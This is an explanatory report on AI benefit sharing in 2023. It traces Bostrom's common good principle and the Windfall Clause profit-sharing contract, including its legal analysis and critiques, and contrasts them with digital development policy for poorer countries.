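# AI benefit sharing in 2023: how company windfall pledges and digital development policy met

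## The problem and the two traditions

AI benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to widen international access to the economic or social gains from artificial intelligence. It raises the question of what people elsewhere would receive if AI produced very large gains in a few firms and countries, and who would owe it to them. Two groups came to this question separately. One was concerned with the long-run future and asked how to bind a company in advance to share an enormous fortune it might one day earn from AI. The other was concerned with present poverty and asked how poorer countries could obtain and use information technology. In 2023, as researchers and governments drafted plans for international AI institutions, both concerns appeared in the same documents.

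*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of benefit sharing. A government or firm can share the resources needed to develop AI (computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, or a portion of company profits or tax revenue. These are poor substitutes for one another. Money can pay for vaccines or roads, whereas access to a chatbot is worth little to someone without electricity. Computing power may let a country build its own systems, but leading states currently restrict access to advanced chips.

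### How unequal the starting point is

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, comes from very few places. Dennis and colleagues counted the United States and China as the main host countries in January 2025, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. Computing power is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research group that tracks AI trends, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

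The use of AI has spread much further than its production. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and that nearly 70% of them live in developing countries. But most of the world's people live in developing countries, and rates of use vary widely. Two in three people use AI tools in some high-income economies, compared with roughly 5% in many low-income ones.

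Whether the gap is growing depends partly on how one measures it. Microsoft (2026) put AI use in the first quarter of 2026 at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, and described the gap as widening. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软报告* (2026), gave Microsoft's figures for the following quarter as 28.8% and 16.2%. The gap grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, but people in the North remained about 1.8 times as likely to use AI, and use in the South grew slightly faster in proportion.

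Even with numbers like these, one could object that markets may spread AI without any help. Dennis and colleagues take this objection seriously, noting that software travels more easily than physical technology, incomes in many poorer countries are rising, and ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama were already available in most countries when they wrote. They answer that deliberate sharing could still make the spread faster and more certain, since people need computers and reliable internet access before they gain much from AI. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) argues that, if governments do nothing, AI could reverse some of the progress many lower-income countries have made in catching up over the past half-century through technology, trade and development.

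### Who would owe it

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing directly to building it, and that an opportunity to benefit is not enough. They give five arguments, based on human rights, beneficence (the duty to do good where one can), the luck of where a person is born, the "global tree of knowledge" from which every inventor draws, and injustice in the rules of the world economy.

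The human rights argument goes back at least to 1948, when Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gave everyone a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed the clause because they saw access to science as a precondition for economic development. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that the argument has limits, two of which matter here. The drafters had states in mind, so it is unclear what a technology company owes. The claim also weakens as people's basic needs are met, and eventually no longer applies.

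That second limit partly explains why there are two traditions. A right to essentials can justify clinics, schools and telephone lines. It gives much less guidance on what should happen to a fortune far larger than the cost of ending poverty, which is the kind of fortune the first group had in mind.

### The windfall tradition

The windfall tradition runs from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's common good principle of 2014 to the Windfall Clause of 2020, a proposed promise by AI companies to give away part of any extreme profits. In its typical scenario, one developer succeeds so completely that its income becomes a noticeable fraction of world output. The developer's home government could tax that income, but people in other countries would have no vote over the tax and no claim on the revenue.

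The scenario assumes that someone builds transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. It also owes much to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Philosophers in Oxford coined that term in the later 2010s, after Bostrom had published his principle, but the concern is older. If transformative AI settled who holds wealth and power for a very long time, the terms people agreed beforehand would matter more than almost anything they did afterwards. People can favour a windfall promise without being longtermists, but longtermism mostly explains why anyone worked on the problem years before such profits existed.

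The tradition was based in a small set of research institutes in Oxford, above all the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005 and which closed in 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which published the report by Dennis and colleagues, began there. These researchers had close ties to AI companies, which were already using similar language. OpenAI's 2018 charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle, as Dennis and colleagues point out, and Google DeepMind's mission is to ensure that AI benefits everyone, though neither statement specifies an amount, a date or a recipient.

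### The development tradition

The development tradition covers policy and research on using digital technology to raise living standards in poorer countries. Its people work in UN agencies, aid donors and university departments of development studies. Many would call their field ICT4D (information and communication technologies for development), which both studies and runs such projects. Since 2015 much of this work has used the vocabulary of the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals and 169 targets that UN member states adopted for 2030. Progress has been slow. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2024 UN estimate that only 17% of the targets were on track.

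In this tradition's scenario, gaps in connectivity, skills and income persist as each new technology arrives, and there is no single winner. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, measures the most basic gap, connectivity, every year. ITU (2026) estimated that 2 billion people remain offline, and that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet against 32% in low-income ones. The gap is wider for 5G, which covers 86% of the population in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. Price is part of the reason. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs a median of 6.1% of average national income per person, about three times the level the agency treats as affordable.

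A free AI model would therefore directly reach, at most, about a third of the people in low-income countries. These countries lack what development researchers call absorptive capacity, which is the skills, infrastructure and firms needed to use a technology they are given. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions as the constraints. It argues that developing economies stand to gain most from cheap, task-specific "small AI" that fits local languages and needs, and should leave frontier models to others.

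Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use the telephone to show why donors might provide technology when they could send cash. In low-income countries, phones have supported people's livelihoods, improved the flow of information and helped with public health and emergencies, without the conditions and distortions that often come with foreign aid. The example is encouraging, though much AI depends more on its user's surroundings than a phone does.

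The two traditions also depend on different forecasts. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology with ordinary profits, companies will never owe anything under their windfall pledges, but the problem that the development tradition addresses will remain. Economists have not settled which forecast is more likely. Dennis and colleagues cite some who expect a modest effect on productivity and others who want governments to plan for automation that drives significant growth within a decade.

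### Why the proposals came in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its much stronger successor, GPT-4, in March 2023. Within days, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked laboratories in an open letter to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

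Calls for new institutions followed quickly. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts how three OpenAI founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an equivalent for superintelligence to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon backed the idea. In June, two UN agencies, UNESCO in Paris and the ITU in Geneva, hosted expert workshops. Carnegie Council (2023) drew on these for a framework for international governance that began with a global AI observatory.

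Two longer proposals came out that summer. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible bodies, including a Frontier AI Collaborative to spread access to advanced systems. In August, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed extending standards, licensing and liability for civilian AI to the global level. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023) attributed the wave of interest to growing awareness of what advanced AI could do to the world.

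Most of this activity was driven by fear of accidents and misuse, and benefit sharing was a smaller part of the 2023 debate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) shows that proposals borrowing from nuclear governance were especially likely to use it as a model for setting safety standards and checking that countries comply. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by the legal research group LawAI, sorts the proposed bodies into seven types, and only the last is about distribution.

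Trade policy worked against sharing. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Ho and colleagues note that Japan and the Netherlands had controls as well. One reason for such controls is that AI is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both peaceful and harmful ends. Anyone designing a scheme to spread AI now had to account for governments that could decide which foreigners received the hardware, whatever a company might have promised.

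### Five questions for seven cases

One interpretation is that the two traditions converged in 2023, but others fit the same facts. Ho and colleagues write about sustainable development and absorptive capacity, which are the development tradition's terms. Yet all eleven of them listed affiliations with universities, research institutes or AI companies in Britain, Canada or the United States, and none with an aid agency. They may have combined the two traditions or just borrowed some vocabulary. It is also possible that neither tradition had much influence and that states took up sharing for their own reasons. Dennis and colleagues observe that the US government, for example, might support sharing to further its economic and security interests.

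Shared words cannot decide between these readings. Seven cases between 2003 and 2023 offer a better test, with the same five questions for each:

1. Who is bound: a company, a state, an international body, or nobody in particular?
2. What triggers the duty: a level of profit, a dangerous capability, a country's poverty, or simply a signature?
3. What is transferred: money, access to systems, or the means to build them?
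4. Who receives it: individuals, governments, or all of humanity?
5. What enforces it: a contract, a market penalty, inspection, or goodwill?

If the two traditions merged, the answers proposed in 2023 should address who must share and what triggers that obligation, which are the windfall tradition's concerns, and also draw on the development tradition's knowledge of what recipients can use. If the traditions only met, the proposals should use terms from both but take their answers from one.

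The three-point seat belt illustrates these questions. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed it in 1959. According to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, the company filed an "open" patent that let rival manufacturers use the design without paying royalties. Volvo bound only itself, and it made the decision after internal discussion, not because its profits had reached a threshold. It gave other carmakers the right to use the design, but no money. They benefited directly, and people who rode in cars benefited through them. Enforcement was hardly an issue because Volvo had nothing left to deliver once competitors were building the belt. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates of 250,000 to 350,000 lives saved in the United States alone. People without cars gained far less, and a development economist would probably have started with them.

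## Bostrom's common good principle, 2014

Most of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about how to control a machine far more intelligent than people. Late in the book he asks who should gain if that works, and proposes a moral norm he calls the common good principle. Under this principle, anyone who develops superintelligence should do so solely for everyone's benefit, and the result should serve "widely shared ethical ideals". In an endnote he extends this concern to animals and any digital minds, and adds that no single developer may replace everyone else's moral intuitions with its own.

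Bostrom had held a similar view for more than a decade. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he argued that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of what a superintelligence could provide. He thought the first such machine might have no rivals, so the goal its designers gave it could determine who benefited. He worried that they would build it to serve only themselves or whoever had commissioned it. He cared less about the exact division because, if the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee someone a very long and very good life.

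In 2003 Bostrom treated sharing as an engineering problem, because a machine with philanthropic goals would share without any contract. By 2014 he was also addressing the people and firms that would own the machine. This made sharing a question of governance, since owners can promise to share before the machine exists.

### From a race to a norm

Bostrom argues for the principle using a model in which several teams race to build superintelligence. Each team's performance depends on its ability and luck, safety precautions reduce it, and the team that performs best wins. If the teams are equally able, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so each has a reason to take fewer than the others until none takes any. The race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams and when teams know how far the others have got.

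A team that will share in the winner's gains loses less by coming second, which makes the race safer. Bostrom therefore treats distribution as partly a safety problem.

The model is crude. *Superintelligence 28*, a 2015 post for an online reading group on the book, includes the objection that a winner gains nothing by destroying the world, so rivals would probably spend something on safety, though too little. In comments included in the post, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that safety and capability trade off so neatly because, for example, customers might reward careful companies. He also notes that many of Bostrom's proposals assume AI will improve very fast once it nears human level. I think this objection is more serious for benefit sharing, because slow progress by many firms might produce many ordinary fortunes and no windfall.

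Bostrom proposes collaboration as the remedy for racing, and he thinks it should start early. While nobody knows which project will win, a promise to share works like insurance for all of them. Once one project is clearly ahead, it has much less to gain from the deal. He also expects broad collaborations to share more widely, partly because members give up less to include outsiders when there are fewer of them. If 90% of the world's people already belonged, members would have to give up at most 10% of what they held to bring everyone else up to the same level.

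Bostrom argues that self-interest should also lead people to support the principle, because most would much prefer one galaxy's worth of resources for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. He concedes that this doesn't hold for utilitarians who value each additional happy life equally, and that people who want to be the richest can't all succeed. Even ordinary greed might have no limit if money could buy a lifespan a thousand times longer. These exceptions could matter a lot, since the people leading a race to build superintelligence may be unusually ambitious.

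But in 2014 it was too early for a formal agreement. Few people took superintelligence seriously, and there was no clear route to it. A joint project might also have sped up the technology before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bostrom therefore proposed collaborating through a moral norm, which needed no treaty and would not accelerate research. Starting early would give the norm time to become established.

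### A pledge above a trillion dollars

Bostrom wanted the principle to allow commercial development. He suggested that a firm could satisfy it by adopting a "windfall clause". Profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, would go to shareholders and other claimants as usual. The firm would distribute anything above the ceiling to all of humanity, either evenly or by some other universal moral standard.

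A firm with $1.5 trillion in profit would owe $500 billion under this pledge, or about $68 for each of the roughly 7.3 billion people alive in 2014. To pay everyone $1,000, it would need a profit of $8.3 trillion, about a tenth of world output that year. The pledge would become important to recipients only at profits far larger than any company has ever earned.

This also makes the promise cheap to sign. Its expected cost is the size of the payment multiplied by the chance of having to make it. If a firm has a one-in-a-million chance of owing $500 billion in a given year, the expected cost for that year is $500,000. Bostrom adds that managers and investors ordinarily ignore such remote possibilities. If enough firms signed, the rest of humanity would have a valuable guarantee, because it would hold whichever firm won.

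However, the pledge's expected cost rises as a windfall becomes more likely. At a one-in-a-hundred chance, the same pledge costs $5 billion a year in expectation, and a firm that has made the money faces the full $500 billion. The firm therefore has the strongest reasons to escape the pledge when it comes due. Bostrom addresses this in a single qualification, that the guarantee is worth having insofar as people can trust the commitments.

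He thought states could make a similar promise for an extreme scenario. If one state's economy ever exceeded a very high share of world output, perhaps 90%, it would distribute the excess evenly. In an endnote, he considered letting the winner keep somewhat more than an equal share of the excess, to preserve its incentive to produce. He also considered stating the pledge in terms of influence over the future instead of dollars.

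### Payment for a shared risk

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016, revised 2018) develops two arguments for sharing that appear briefly in the book. Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The three ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change a reader's views about distribution, whatever those are, and they defend no particular theory of justice.

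One argument concerns risk and uses the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence could kill everyone, its developers expose her to that danger without her consent. Fairness therefore requires that she also get a share of the benefits if things go well.

Bostrom and his co-authors generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks others impose on them, especially where nobody could compensate them for the harm itself. Liability law usually makes the responsible party pay only after damage occurs, which doesn't work for a catastrophe that leaves no victims alive to sue.

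The argument needs no premise about equality or poverty. Unlike the human rights argument, it does not weaken as people's basic needs are met, because rich people's lives are at risk too. But it does not specify how much developers owe, and those who think the danger is tiny will conclude that they owe very little. Since everyone bears the risk, a banker in Zurich has the same claim as the girl in Azerbaijan, whereas the development tradition would start from the difference between them.

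Bostrom and colleagues also caution that if governments charge innovators for the risks they impose without crediting them for the benefits they spread, this may discourage experiments that are good for society.

### A small share of a much larger economy

The other argument is that extreme growth would make generosity very cheap. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for every person on Earth, paid for with 5% of world output. The arithmetic runs as follows:

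1. For 7.6 billion people, the payments come to $304 trillion a year.
2. For $304 trillion to be 5% of world output, the total must be about $6,080 trillion.
3. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries. The economy would have to grow about 75-fold on the first measure and just under 50-fold on the second.
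4. Six doublings multiply an economy by 64, which falls between the two.

World output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century. At that pace, six doublings would take around 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that, after machines reach human-level intelligence, the economy could double every year or even every month. Six doublings would then take six years or six months.

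In the 2017 economy, the same 5% would have given each person only about $530 a year. That would mean a lot to someone in extreme poverty, but it is far below a comfortable income. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the case for a guaranteed income would be much stronger in the larger economy, where it would buy far more and take a smaller share of output.

They call the resulting goal "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small positive number. Making people more generous may matter most today, but in a vastly richer world it would matter most that generosity never fell to zero. If a state were so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone on Earth an excellent life, giving 0.1% instead of nothing would make an enormous difference, while giving 10% instead of 0.1% might hardly matter.

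The minimum share depends on the growth assumed. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary of the paper, suggests that 0.00001% of output might cover the $40,000 income. By the same arithmetic, that would take about 25 doublings.

The small-share argument covers only claims to which cost is the sole objection, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. A government that wants a rival to stay weak will object to helping it, however little the help costs. A guaranteed minimum is also compatible with extreme inequality, since a handful of people could own the other 95% of output. The paper treats the concentration of wealth and power as a separate problem, which the small-share argument does not help solve.

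### From Asilomar to OpenAI

Researchers at a conference in Asilomar, California, drew up the 23 guidelines in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which have since collected more than 5,700 signatures. The last guideline, headed "Common Good", is almost a copy of Bostrom's sentence. Its main addition is that superintelligence should benefit humanity "rather than one state or organization". Under two others, AI in general should benefit as many people as possible, and the prosperity it creates should be shared broadly.

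Under the Asilomar principles, developers should also cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety. Bostrom had linked this idea to benefit sharing, which he saw as one way to make a race between developers less intense. The principles list the two ideas separately, with no indication that one might help with the other.

OpenAI's connection to Bostrom is harder to establish, since the company was already using similar language before Asilomar. According to Fortune (2026), which compared the company's filings, OpenAI's 2016 and 2017 mission statements called for AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The corresponding heading in the 2018 Charter is "Broadly distributed benefits", without the word "evenly".

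Under that heading, OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that unduly concentrate power. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, but the Charter gives humanity no way to enforce this one.

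The Charter is more specific about racing than about sharing benefits. If another safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. The Charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI would still have to decide whether a rival qualified, but outsiders could argue about whether the condition had been met, which they can't do with the promise to share benefits because it has no such condition.

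OpenAI has since moved further from a promise of its own. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) keeps the mission of benefiting all of humanity and adds "universal prosperity" as a goal. He expects cheap, widely available AI to bring about much of this prosperity, and says governments may need to consider new economic models so that everyone can take part. His list of principles omits the fiduciary duty and the promise to stop competing.

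### A norm without a payer

The principle clearly answers only one of this report's five questions: the recipients are all of humanity. It binds nobody in particular and doesn't specify whether people should receive money, access or the means to build AI themselves. Superintelligence is the trigger, but no one is responsible for declaring that it has arrived. The only enforcement is moral pressure. Bostrom's windfall clause specifies a payer and a threshold, but he offered it as an example of what a firm might do, and the principle doesn't require it.

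"Widely shared ethical ideals" is just as open to interpretation. People broadly agree that needless suffering is bad, but they disagree about distribution, which the principle is supposed to govern. Equal shares, priority for the poor and extra rewards for the inventors all have many supporters. Bostrom says the principle is compatible with "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more carefully. That would leave the superintelligence to decide how to distribute the benefits, which is little help to a company drafting a pledge before one exists.

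The computer scientist Bill Hibbard saw the same problem in the Asilomar version. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, he objects that the public has to trust technology elites to settle the ambiguities reasonably. "Sharing" could mean subsistence payments for people who lose their jobs and enormous wealth for others. A participant in the 2015 reading group predicted that everyone would support the principle until someone gained an advantage, and that the winner would then keep the gains.

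Bostrom wrote that pious words would not make a dangerous technology safe, but he hoped that people's thinking might gradually follow their words. He described the principle's vague wording as a starting point. Responsible people and organisations would adopt it voluntarily, more would endorse it later, and eventually states would write it into law and treaties. Along the way, somebody would have to turn it into specific requirements that others could verify.

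This is a fair reply to the charge of vagueness, because few would have signed a detailed contract in 2014. It also gives a standard for judging what followed, and by that standard the norm spread much faster than it became specific. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes a commitment by Anthropic to develop AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The commitment is in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it has more legal weight than a mission statement, but it doesn't specify a sum or what people would receive.

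The profit pledge took longer to develop. Cullen O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that people at the Future of Humanity Institute had been excited about Bostrom's clause for a while but had done little with it. They were unsure whether a company's directors could legally promise to give away its profits, given their duties to shareholders. O'Keefe arrived as an intern in the summer of 2018 and took up that question, which led to the detailed contract of 2020.

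## The Windfall Clause, 2020

The contract that grew out of O'Keefe's internship appeared in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Its six authors included Dafoe and Flynn, Bostrom's earlier co-authors. Bostrom had described his profit pledge in a few lines. *The Windfall Clause* worked out who would sign such a pledge, what they would owe and why a court would hold them to it. O'Keefe and colleagues were "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted", but they mainly wanted to give people a definite proposal to debate.

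### How the contract works

A signatory firm makes its promise to a distributor, a body that receives the money and spends it or hands it out. The distributor is a party to the contract, so it can sue if the firm doesn't pay.

Each year the signatory would compare its profit with gross world product, the total yearly output of all countries. Profit means income before tax, ideally for the whole corporate group, and a designated body such as the World Bank would supply the world output figure. A formula called the windfall function would then set the payment. O'Keefe and colleagues treat a yearly profit of roughly 1% of gross world product or more as a windfall, but they start the payments at about 0.1%.

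"The Windfall Clause" defines windfall profits as a share of world output because a fixed sum could become outdated. If AI made the world economy ten times larger, a trillion-dollar profit might be ordinary.

The report applies an illustrative version of the function to a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD expects world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
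|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

This firm would give away 9.8% of its profit. The brackets work like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket, so a signatory always keeps more by earning more. The 1% rate is close to what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. The 20% rate is slightly below the average corporate tax rate, and the firm would owe it on top of its taxes. A firm whose profit equaled 10% of world output would pay about 18% of that profit.

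When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, they found only one company above the first threshold, the oil producer Saudi Aramco. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned the equivalent of about 0.06% of world output in 2018.

Some AI companies have since passed the first threshold. World output in 2025 was about $117 trillion, which puts the first threshold at $117 billion and the second at $1.17 trillion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $159 billion before tax that year and would have owed 1% of the $42 billion above the first threshold, or about $420 million. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, earned about $141 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026 and would have owed about $240 million. The two payments together would have come to about eight cents for each person alive. Alphabet's profit would have to grow more than sevenfold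 before the 20% rate applied.

O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately included small early payments. A firm that has paid for years will find it harder to claim that it never meant the promise to be binding, and the distributor can learn its job while the sums are small. If Alphabet and Nvidia had signed in 2020, they would now be making these early payments.

### What the promise costs on the day of signing

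The Clause is voluntary, so it has to look cheap to the firms that might sign it. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate its cost using the 2060 example, assuming that a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching that profit by 2060 and would owe $488.12 billion every year from then on. They discount the payments at 10% a year, because money due later is worth less today.

The report discounts each payment by multiplying it by 0.9 for every year of delay. This values the whole stream of payments at $64.9 billion, so a 1% chance of owing it has an expected cost of $649 million. A 10% discount rate normally means dividing by 1.1 for each year, which shrinks distant sums less. The small difference compounds over four decades and raises the expected cost to about $1.08 billion.

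The largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave about $414 million in the same 2010 dollars. A rich technology company could afford either the report's figure, which is roughly 60% higher, or the corrected one, which is 2.6 times Gilead's donation.

The estimate is much more sensitive to the date of the windfall. If the same windfall were 10 years away instead of 41, the report's method would give an expected cost of about $17 billion. If the chance of success also rose from 1% to 10%, the expected cost would be $170 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the project as time-sensitive for this reason.

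### Why a court might allow it

Doubts about directors' duties to shareholders had held up work in Oxford on Bostrom's idea. To settle them, O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where more large American corporations are incorporated than in any other state.

Delaware allows companies to give to charity, and under the business judgment rule its courts largely defer to managers, even if the benefit to the company is intangible or uncertain. Gifts must also be reasonable. The courts use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate donations, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In the only Delaware case on this point, the court approved donations to a museum that one side valued at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The $488 billion payment might pass the reasonableness test, but a much larger windfall would not.

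O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should instead judge the promise by its expected cost when the firm made it. They compare the promise to stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a price set in advance. In 2005 Facebook, valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted a large block of options to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He used them in 2012 and 2013 for a gain of more than $5.3 billion before tax. The grant was probably reasonable when Facebook made it, even though $5.3 billion would be absurd pay for running a $100 million company.

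The comparison with stock options works well for timing but less well for purpose. Stock options reward someone for making the company more valuable, whereas a donation has to benefit the company some other way, such as by improving its reputation.

O'Keefe and colleagues also consider a shareholder who sues once the windfall arrives. Under Delaware precedent, carrying out an existing contract is not a new wrong, so a shareholder would normally have about three years from the signing to sue. Judges are also reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of an innocent third party, in this case the distributor. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the law could still produce a strange result, in which directors could lawfully make the promise but not lawfully keep it. They expect courts to avoid this by treating both as lawful.

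All of this depends on the windfall being unlikely when the firm signs. If large profits were imminent, signing could breach the directors' duties. As a windfall becomes more likely, the promise therefore becomes both more expensive and legally riskier.

Chinese company law seemed more favorable because it requires companies to "bear social responsibilities", though this requirement is not enforceable. None of the six authors was an expert on Chinese company law, and they describe their reading as preliminary.

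### What a firm gains

O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to gain goodwill among customers, staff and governments. One study they cite found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. Even a small part of that saving would matter to companies competing for AI researchers, but researchers may not be much impressed by a promise to share unlikely profits decades from now.

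The political motive seems stronger. A company that earned a noticeable share of world output would have reason to fear special taxes or seizure, and foreign governments might leave it alone if their own citizens stood to gain from its success. The report cites a precedent from the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium while the atomic bomb was being developed. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, the company offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

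### Who would get the money

The report leaves the choice of recipients open, including whether states should get equal shares or shares based on population, and whether poorer states should receive more money or receive it sooner. It outlines three possible distributors, one of which, the AI for Good Fund, would pay for AI projects that serve the SDGs.

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be a grant-making body run by experts in fields such as public health and economics. They would pay only for projects with good evidence of doing a lot for each dollar. Because the fund could control enormous sums, most of its rules are there to prevent corruption:

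- Several managers would have to approve each grant, or any of them could veto a suspicious one.
- Managers would come from different countries and live in different countries, and could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own.
- An outside party would have a contractual right to sue managers who misused the money, since public officials rarely pursue charities.

The best opportunities would mostly be in the poorest countries, and people elsewhere might object to receiving nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that every country could get a set amount, possibly in proportion to its population.

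The Windfall Trust would instead make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. Its trustees could pay the money out or invest it for later, and beneficiaries could hold them to account under ordinary trust law. There might be several trusts in different countries, so payments could move elsewhere if a government seized one. The trust could also offer to buy the successful firm or its assets, which would return some of the money to investors.

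If $488 billion a year were divided equally among 10 billion people, each would get about $49. Someone living on $2 a day would gain more than three weeks' income, while someone in a rich country would barely notice. If the fund spent the same money on the poorest billion, it would have $488 a year for each of them. The report also cites the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that malaria prevention and deworming do more good per dollar than cash.

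This is as close as the Clause comes to the development tradition. Because it transfers money, it avoids much of the problem of absorptive capacity, but it also barely addresses whether a poor country could ever build or run the technology that produced the windfall.

### Getting out of the contract

O'Keefe and colleagues expect firms to look for loopholes, and they try to close the obvious ones. To stop a signatory from shifting profits to a subsidiary, the contract could cover the whole corporate group. A signatory could not lawfully avoid the payment by first distributing its money as dividends, because dividends may come only from what remains after a company's liabilities, which would include a binding Clause payment. If it sold its AI to a firm that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit, and it would owe a share of that under the Clause.

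The AI safety researcher Jan Leike wrote a critique of the clause in 2020, which O'Keefe published in 2022 under his first name, Cullen, as *Jan Leike* (Cullen, 2022). Leike imagines a signatory that makes $11 trillion in a year. He argues that the firm could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on escaping the contract for that year alone. The people drafting the contract today might have $10 million, a generous budget for something that may never matter, and they would have to anticipate every argument that a million times as much money could buy.

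Leike looked for legal battles nearly as lopsided and found none. In the American states' case against the tobacco companies, which ended in a $206 billion settlement, the states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion. The companies would have had to defend themselves on less than $8,000 for the ratio to reach a million to one. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars suing two campaigners who had about £30,000, a ratio still below a thousand to one.

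His $10 trillion figure assumes that the Clause takes nearly everything above the first trillion. In a $100 trillion economy, the illustrative function would take about $2.3 trillion of an $11 trillion profit. The firm would have less reason to fight, but the amount at stake would still be 230,000 times the drafting budget. A better reply is that legal spending has diminishing returns. Once the firm has hired a few hundred excellent lawyers, the outcome depends mostly on the contract, the facts and the judge.

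The distributor's legal defence could also grow with the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the signatory pay the distributor's legal fees and that the distributor own part of the company. They also suggest giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court. Leike's point is harder to answer if the firm can influence lawmakers and judges, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that no contract is safe where the rule of law has failed.

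A law student's series of posts, shelved in 2023, examined the Clause under English law and found a different weakness. *England & Wales & Windfalls* agrees with the Delaware analysis that directors could sign without breaching their duties. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that English law may offer little remedy if a firm breaks the contract before the windfall, for instance by selling promising technology to an outsider. English courts can award damages for a lost chance, but not if the chance amounts to "remote speculation", so a sceptical judge might decide that the distributor had lost almost nothing. The court could order the firm to keep its promise, but not if that meant breaking a contract with a buyer who had acted in good faith.

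Breaking the contract would then often cost less than keeping it. The low probability of a windfall makes the promise lawful to sign in Delaware, but it could also mean that a lawsuit in England would recover almost nothing.

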